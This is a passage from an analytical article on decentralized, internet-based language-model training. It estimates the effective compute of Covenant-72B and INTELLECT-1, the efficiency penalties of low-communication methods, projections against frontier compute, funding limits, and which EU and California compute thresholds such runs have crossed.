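Data centers lose training time too. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, 419 of them unexpected. Hardware faults caused or probably caused about 78 percent of the unexpected ones. All the chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Adding chips also made each one slightly less productive. Utilization fell from 43 to 41 percent when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. The time INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B lost to communicating over the internet is therefore not very different from what a large cluster loses for other reasons.

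### What Epoch AI's speed comparison measures

As noted earlier, Epoch AI's figure of 9e17 FLOP/s for Templar, Covenant-72B's network, is probably a theoretical peak, while its 3e20 for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta already allows for 30 percent utilization. The length of the run supports this reading. At 9e17 FLOP/s, Covenant-72B would have taken

4.75 × 10^23 ÷ 9 × 10^17 ≈ 530,000 seconds

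or about six days. It took roughly 91, so the network's average speed was about 6e16 FLOP/s, 15 times lower than Epoch AI's figure.

Three adjustments turn the network's 8-bit peak of 8.8e17 FLOP/s into its actual speed:

- Counting 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic halves it. The team fine-tuned the model in a 16-bit format and presumably used one in pretraining as well.
- Leaving out participants whose updates the validator didn't accept reduces it by a further factor of 1.4.
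- Applying the actual utilization of 20 percent reduces it by a factor of 5.

Together these come to a factor of about 14.5, which leaves 6e16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI doesn't say how it obtained 9e17, so this interpretation is an inference, but it explains the whole discrepancy without further assumptions.

The Atlanta site's peak speed is about 1,100 times Templar's, and its useful speed is about 5,000 times Templar's. The earlier figure of 4,400 assumed the larger number of tokens per round. The site could have performed all of Covenant-72B's training operations in 26 minutes and Grok 4's in 19 days.

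The 5,000-fold difference in speed is larger than the 1,000-fold gap in training compute because the compute gap is measured against Grok 4, a model from 2025, while the speed difference is measured against an entire site that could train a larger model. It is unknown whether a company has used a site like that for a single run of several months, which is also why the 2026 frontier is uncertain.

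### Why decentralized training learns less per operation

The calculations so far treat all operations as equally useful, but a model may learn less per operation in low-communication training than it would in a data center. Effective compute adjusts for this. If a decentralized run needs 1.5 times as much compute as a centralized one to reach the same quality, its effective compute is its FLOP divided by 1.5.

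Three features of the method can reduce quality: the long intervals between exchanges, the number of separate copies and the compression of updates.

Between exchanges, each site adjusts its own copy of the model using only its own text, so longer intervals give the copies more time to drift apart. When the sites average their changes, some of these cancel out, and the average may point in a worse direction than if every step had used text from all the sites.

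Charles and colleagues tried intervals of 1 to 300 steps between exchanges. Surprisingly, exchanging after every step gave the highest loss, or prediction error. Among the longer intervals, loss rose as the interval grew. The increase was smaller for larger models, which suggests that infrequent exchanges harm them less.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite trend at an interval of 1,000 steps. The longer interval made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The two results may be compatible if 1,000 steps is too long. INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 steps and Covenant-72B's of 30 are within the range where Charles and colleagues found only a modest effect.

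**Many copies.** For a fixed amount of text, adding copies means that each one sees a smaller share. Each copy then has to take fewer steps or use smaller, noisier batches, and the sites have more diverging versions to average. Charles and colleagues measured this effect with models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for each size and number of copies. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones. Lower loss is better:

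| Model size | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 copy | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

These differences look tiny, but loss falls very slowly as compute increases, so even a small difference can correspond to a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues fitted the formula

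loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of copies. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N. Keeping the loss the same while increasing the number of copies from 1 to M therefore requires

M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ M^0.24

times as much compute. For 8 copies, that is a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI, working from the same study, puts it at 1.5.

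Epoch AI extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and estimates that efficiency falls by a factor of 6. It assumes that each eightfold increase in copies reduces efficiency by another factor of 1.5. Going from 1 to 10,000 copies takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. The fitted formula gives nearly 9 instead. Neither figure is reliable, because Charles and colleagues tested no more than 8 copies.

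The 6x figure also doesn't apply to the runs that have taken place so far. The factor depends on the number of separate copies of the model, not the number of chips. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 copies and Covenant-72B had about 17 on average, for which Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 1.7.

Even this might be too high for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's baseline is DiLoCo with one copy, which did slightly better than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, 8 copies needed only about 1.25 times as much compute at 2.4 billion parameters. Second, with 8 copies, the increase in loss over ordinary training shrank as models grew, from 3.9 percent for the smallest model to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion parameters.

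The penalty may not disappear at larger sizes, however. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, and according to these curves, DiLoCo with 4 copies should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. But in their larger tests, its loss was 0.18 percent higher than ordinary training's at 4 billion and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. The settings for those tests were predictions and may not have been ideal, but the results give little support for extrapolating the curves to a 72-billion-parameter model.

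*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested far more copies, up to 128, on smaller models, with an exchange every 30 steps. Every low-communication method it tested got worse relative to ordinary training as the number of copies grew. IsoLoCo, a new method of combining the updates, reduced this loss of quality but didn't eliminate it.

**Compressed updates.** Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression follows directly from its settings. Each of the 64 changes that a participant sends out of every 4,096 takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for every uncompressed change:

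(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Against 16-bit updates, which many developers use, the compression would be only 73-fold.

Participants add the changes they hold back to their next update, so a change that keeps pointing in the same direction eventually becomes large enough to send. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that these accumulated changes can also fill the role of momentum in DiLoCo. In their test, removing momentum from DiLoCo raised its loss from 2.76 to 2.87.

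The paper that introduced SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, includes a controlled comparison, revised in July 2026. All the models had 512 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The low-communication methods used 8 copies of the model, which exchanged updates every 15 steps. The last column converts the losses into compute with the formula above, but only approximately, because the formula comes from different data.

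| Method | Share of changes sent | Loss | Approximate compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.69 | 1.0 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 1.1 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 1.7 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.1 |

Covenant-72B sent 1.56 percent of its changes, a share between those of the two SparseLoCo settings. The results support the claim that heavy compression does little harm compared with DiLoCo, and at the milder setting SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo. But neither setting quite matched ordinary training, and the stronger compression clearly worsened the results. Sarfi and some of his coauthors work for Covenant AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

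### Do the finished models show a penalty?

The best available full-size comparison for the decentralized Covenant-72B is K2-65B, which its developers trained in an ordinary cluster with about 15 percent more compute. On the seven tests in *Covenant-72B*, the decentralized model scored higher on three and lower on four, averaging 69.6 percent to K2-65B's 69.3 percent.

This makes a large penalty unlikely. If Covenant-72B's training had been 6 times less efficient than centralized training, the model would be about as good as one trained centrally with 8e22 FLOP, which would be unlikely to match K2-65B. Differences in the data could easily hide a smaller penalty. For example, the final phase of training on selected text raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 percent, and without it the model would have scored below K2-65B. Covenant AI acknowledges that such comparisons aren't fully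 controlled.

INTELLECT-1's results are also consistent with a modest loss of efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at about the same time. In the developers' own tests, however, INTELLECT-1 was roughly level with Meta's much older LLaMA-7B. It did slightly better on MMLU (37.5 against 35.1 percent) and on a science test, but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (72.3 against 78.2 percent). LLaMA-7B is a smaller model trained on the same number of tokens, so INTELLECT-1 needed over 40 percent more compute for a similar result. Differences in the training data could also explain this, since a fifth of INTELLECT-1's main dataset was computer code.

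### The gap in effective compute

For Covenant-72B, a penalty of 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate. It comes from applying Epoch AI's rule to 17 copies, and it falls between the two SparseLoCo results. The range runs from 1.1, the better of those results, to about 2.5, the worse result adjusted for 17 copies instead of 8. These figures already include the effect of compression, because the SparseLoCo tests combined compressed updates with several copies.

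Covenant-72B's effective compute is then

4.75 × 10^23 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

with a range of 1.9e23 to 4.3e23. INTELLECT-1 had about 8 machines on average while it was training, so its penalty is about 1.5 and its effective compute about 4e22.

| Comparison | Raw gap | Assumed penalty | Effective gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: Gemini 1.0 Ultra and INTELLECT-1 | 830 | 1.5 | about 1,250 |
| 2026: Grok 4 and Covenant-72B | 1,050 | 1.7 | about 1,800 (1,150 to 2,600) |
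| 2026: informal estimate for Mythos 5 and Covenant-72B | 2,700 | 1.7 | about 4,700 |

The penalty makes the gap larger in both years, so it has little effect on the trend. Against Grok 4, the gap grew by about 45 percent in effective compute, compared with 25 percent in raw FLOP. If Covenant-72B's penalty was only 1.1 and INTELLECT-1's was 1.5, the effective gap shrank by about 7 percent instead. Both results are consistent with a gap that has held steady or widened since 2024, and they differ by less than the uncertainty about the 2026 frontier.

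The time lag is more sensitive to the penalty. With a penalty of 1.5 or more, Covenant-72B's effective compute falls below GPT-3's, and its lag jumps from about 4.3 years to 5.8 because frontier compute grew slowly between GPT-3 and Gopher. INTELLECT-1's lag was between 4.5 and 4.8 years before any penalty. The slight shortening of the lag since 2024 therefore disappears under a realistic penalty for lost quality.

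## Could decentralized runs catch up, and which legal thresholds have they crossed?

Decentralized runs could catch up with the frontier in the early 2030s if they grew 20-fold a year again, but at their recent pace of about fivefold a year they never would. Covenant-72B used more than 1e23 FLOP, the usual threshold in EU guidelines for a general-purpose model. A run would need 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach the EU's next threshold and 210 times as much to reach California's.

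### When would the two trends meet?

The time to catch up depends on the gap and on how much faster decentralized compute grows:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

With a gap of 1,000 and growth rates of 20-fold and fivefold, the gap shrinks fourfold each year:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 6.91 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs would take five and a half years to catch up at the same two growth rates. With the gap shrinking fourfold a year, that implies a starting gap of 4^5.5, or about 2,000-fold. This is twice the round figure in the same article but close to the 1,700-fold gap between Grok 4 and Consilience. Counting from the article's publication in December 2025, the two trends would meet in mid-2031.

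The growth rates matter much more than the size of the gap. The next table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026.

| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a gap of 1,050 (Grok 4) | Years to close a gap of 2,700 (informal estimate for Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 | 11 |
| 5-fold | 4-fold | 31 | 35 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | never | never |
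| 4.7-fold | 5-fold | never, and the gap widens | never, and the gap widens |

The bottom row uses the measured rate from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. If Covenant-72B finished a month earlier than assumed, that rate was 5.2-fold and the formula gives almost 180 years, which is still effectively never. In the top row, an efficiency penalty of 1.7 would add about five months.

### How much computing could a network gather?

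If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a decentralized run would need about 3.5e30 FLOP to match it in mid-2031, or 7,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. Epoch AI thinks larger internet runs are technically feasible but doubts that their developers will find enough chips this decade. It compares these runs with large networks built for other purposes.

One is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, for use in drug discovery. At its peak it reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days at that speed, a network would perform

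2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 44 times the training compute of Covenant-72B and about the same as that of GPT-4. The estimate is generous because it assumes the machines would lose no speed when training a model. At the 20 percent utilization of Covenant-72B's chips, the total would be about 4e24. Folding@home's volunteers also ran separate simulations, so their machines didn't have to keep copies of a shared model synchronized.

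Bitcoin gives a much higher ceiling. Its miners compete by making guesses, called hashes, and together they make about 943 quintillion per second. A mining company reported that each quintillion per second of capacity cost $30 million, including buildings and power equipment, so the whole network is worth almost $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3e27 FLOP. That is six times Grok 4's training compute but less than a thousandth of what the 2031 run would need. Bitcoin's own chips can only compute hashes, so they can't train models, and the comparison shows only how much money a decentralized network has attracted.

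Plenty of suitable chips exist outside the largest sites. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest sites each held less than 2 percent of them. If a tenth of that stock were available for 100 days, it could perform about 2.7e27 16-bit operations at 20 percent utilization.

Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that today's largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster. The low end doesn't fit Epoch AI's figure of 9e17 FLOP/s for Covenant-72B's network, since Folding@home was only 2.7 times faster than that. But Folding@home was about 40 times faster than the 6e16 FLOP/s the network actually achieved, which is more evidence that 9e17 is a theoretical peak.

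With longer runs as well, Epoch AI expects room for 50 to 5,000 times more training compute, and says the current growth rate could therefore last 3 to 6 years. At 20-fold a year, it would last less than half as long:

ln(50) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

The published range fits growth of fourfold a year, which gives 2.8 to 6.1 years. Epoch AI may have mistakenly used the rate at which the gap would close, which is also fourfold a year (20 divided by 5). The claim would be correct if the ceilings rose fivefold a year, but Epoch AI calculates them from fixed figures.

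If the largest decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach the Bitcoin ceiling in early 2029. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would be about 1.6e29 FLOP by then, more than 50 times that ceiling. Even if fast growth resumed, decentralized developers would need far more money than has gone into Bitcoin mining to close the gap.

### What became of the larger runs announced in 2026?

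The decentralized record would have reached about 4.5e24 FLOP by December 2026 on a 20-fold trend from Covenant-72B. Two announcements from the spring seemed like they might lead to a run that large.

One came from Subnet 3, the part of the Bittensor network where Covenant AI had trained its model. Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing the record, and sold about $10 million of the network's digital currency, TAO. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, then rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic and promised a 1-trillion-parameter model. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, the subnet had committed to the second half of May. But TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, which quotes Steeves directly, presents a trillion parameters as a long-term goal, after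 models of 10 billion and 100 billion. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services and seems to be the only source for the May date, so the deadline may never have been firm.

No trillion-parameter run seems to have followed. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reports that by late April the subnet had finished a model with 1 billion parameters and started one with 3.3 billion. The subnet's main result of the summer was Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, though the subnet markets it as having 10 billion.

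Teutonic-I came out of a contest, not a shared training run. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page that accompanies the published model, describes how it worked:

1. A participant took the current best model, called the king, and trained it further alone, with any hardware, data and method.
2. The subnet tested the king and the challenger on the same pieces of text.
3. If the challenger's prediction error was lower by a set margin, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance, the challenger became the new king.

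Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. If they all used similar amounts of compute, more than 90 percent of it went into models that the subnet discarded. Steeves wanted a contest because he thought Covenant AI's system had limited everyone to the same hardware and left little room for better methods. The contest gives participants a reason to look for better data and training methods, but it doesn't combine their chips into a larger machine.

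The subnet hasn't published the number of training tokens, so nobody can place Teutonic-I in the compute ranking. The 4 trillion tokens on its page are the pool from which the subnet drew test passages. To pass Covenant-72B in compute, Teutonic-I would have needed 9.2 trillion training tokens along the line of winning versions. Training on that many tokens before the best version appeared on August 1 would have taken about 100 B200s running continuously at 40 percent utilization. That seems unlikely, because participants had to train one after another, each on their own hardware. The model scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's 67.1, but no one has independently reproduced the result. The page also has no information on whether the developers checked the training data for test questions.

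The next model, Teutonic-II, was still untrained in late August. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description posted by greyAll, lists 110 billion parameters, all set to random values, of which about 7.3 billion are active. Even this model would need about 11 trillion tokens to pass Covenant-72B in training compute. TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper. Here’s what’s interesting about the subnet* claimed in May that Subnet 3 had proved it could train models with more than 80 billion parameters, but named no model. The claim may have been a loose reference to Covenant-72B.

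The original promise was also too vague to compare with other runs. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2e26 FLOP, or 63 years at the average speed of Covenant-72B's network. Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters, took only 3e24 FLOP, about six times as much as Covenant-72B.

BlockEden.xyz doubted that the network could handle a trillion-parameter model, because each exchange would carry 14 times as much data and more participants would mean more dropouts. Memory would be a more basic obstacle. Unless the developers split the model across participants, each one would need 16 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, more than ten times the memory of eight B200s.

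The other announcement was the public retraining of DiLoCoX-107B. In March, 0G Labs promised to document the run throughout and to release the weights, intermediate versions and test results. No finished model or token count seems to have appeared since. In December the company unveiled a model under a different name, 0GM-2.0. The headline of Riley (2026), *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, refers to the model's memory, which doesn't indicate how much compute was used to train it.

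### Better methods and idle chips

Optimists can point to how little compression INTELLECT-1 used. If its developers had sent 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of the changes, each message would have been 8 times smaller. Epoch AI calculates that they could then have trained a model 8 times larger over the same links, with about 64 times the compute if the amount of text grew in proportion. Exchanging parts of the model in the background, while training continues, would allow another doubling in size and four times the compute. Together these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to

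6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Covenant-72B is a test of part of this argument. It was about seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, and bandwidth did not limit it. But it used 7.9 times as much compute, rather than 64 times, because it trained on hardly any more text.

Another hope is that people could pool cheap, scattered GPUs. Macrocosmos, a company on another Bittensor subnet, tried this in 2026 with a 100-billion-parameter model. It cut the model into 16 stages and put each on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Three copies of the model ran on 48 chips in five American data centers. As Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports, training ran about 65 percent as fast as on the same chips in one place. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money:

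6 × 100 billion × 1.1 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/700 of the figure for Covenant-72B. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, it would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

Splitting the model lowered the hourly cost of joining a run but did not make training cheaper. Cruz argues that the economics are compelling because 16 rented A100s cost about $20 an hour, while the eight much faster B200s that a Covenant-72B participant needed cost about $50. Orion-100B cost roughly $60 an hour for 48 hours, which works out to about 2.3e17 operations per dollar. Covenant-72B's accepted work took 295,000 B200-hours, which would cost about $1.8 million at Cruz's price, or 2.6e17 operations per dollar. Costs could fall if the system were able to use chips that their owners may take back at short notice, which rent at discounts of up to 90 percent. Macrocosmos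 plans to try that after a run on a mix of different chips.

According to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*, Chutes, the team behind Paralex, has also demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected nodes. If each node had eight B200s, a month at Covenant-72B's utilization would yield less than 4e22 FLOP, so a demonstration on that scale couldn't come close to the compute record, regardless of the model's size.

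### Who would pay?

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, says it is almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because it applies most strongly to methods that exchange updates after every step, and Covenant-72B exchanged them only about every 20 minutes.

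Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee AI through its hardware, make a stronger argument in the same article. They say only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites. Those companies have little reason to pool their chips over the internet because they can build their own efficient data centers, as Epoch AI also notes. Reinforcement learning could weaken this argument somewhat, since it needs fewer exchanges of data and would be easier to spread across small sites, but Erdil cautions that its effect is very uncertain.

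Smaller chip owners could contribute, but they can also earn money from their chips in other ways, and a decentralized developer has to outbid those uses. On Bittensor, the top earners at the time of BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* were mostly subnets that sold computing power or ran finished models for customers. Cruz also argues that, with the method behind the record runs, anyone with enough memory to take part could in principle train the same model alone. Pooling only makes the training faster, and the benefit shrinks beyond a couple of dozen participants.

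Bittensor pays participants in new TAO. BTC-ECHO reports that the network's daily issuance fell from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO in December 2025. At the $250 per TAO that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Top AI Shutdown Turns Into Bittensor's Biggest Pump In Months* reported in June 2026, that is worth $900,000 a day. If every new TAO for 100 days went to a single training run, it would pay for about

$90 million ÷ $1.8 million ≈ 50 runs the size of Covenant-72B

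or roughly 2.4e25 FLOP, almost the same as the Folding@home ceiling. In practice, more than a hundred subnets share the money, and recipients who sold so much TAO at once would push its price down. The price fell by 20 to 28 percent when Covenant AI left. A run as large as Grok 4 would cost about $1.9 billion at the same rates, so it would need wealthy backers or a network that earned far more from its models than any has so far.

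### Which legal thresholds have decentralized runs crossed?

The laws set thresholds as absolute numbers of operations. A decentralized run can therefore cross one without gaining on the frontier at all.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but gives no compute figure for that category. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

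California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Covenant-72B's 4.75e23 FLOP is almost five times the EU's lower threshold of 1e23 and about a twentieth of the higher one. The EU and California also count fine-tuning, which adds about 1 percent for this model. Even if every rejected update counted, the total would be 6.9e23, still between the two EU thresholds. Consilience had already crossed 1e23 in 2025, after about 420 billion tokens, while INTELLECT-1 was below it at 6e22.

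The next table gives dates for the remaining threshold crossings, counting from March 2026. The chip counts assume another 91-day run at Covenant-72B's utilization, and the costs use the $50 rate.

| Threshold | Size relative to Covenant-72B | Crossing at 5-fold growth | Crossing at 20-fold growth | B200s needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1e25 | 21 times | early 2028 | March 2027 | 2,800 | $39 million |
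| California, 1e26 | 210 times | mid-2029 | end of 2027 | 28,000 | $390 million |

These dates are probably too early. No larger decentralized run with a published size had appeared by December 2026, and if growth resumed only then, each crossing would come nine months later than projected. The thresholds could also change, since the Commission can amend the EU figure and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

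A decentralized run could plausibly cross 1e25 FLOP within a few years, because it would cost less than Nous Research had raised by mid-2025. Crossing 1e25 would also change more for decentralized developers than crossing 1e23 did, because the AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. If the fivefold trend continues, a frontier run in early 2028 would use about 3e28 FLOP. A decentralized model trained with 1/3,000 of that compute could therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models.

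California's threshold is much harder to reach. It is about five times the Folding@home ceiling and four times the compute that all of Bittensor's new currency could buy in 100 days. Renting enough chips to reach it would cost more than twice what the most prominent decentralized-training companies had raised in total by mid-2025.
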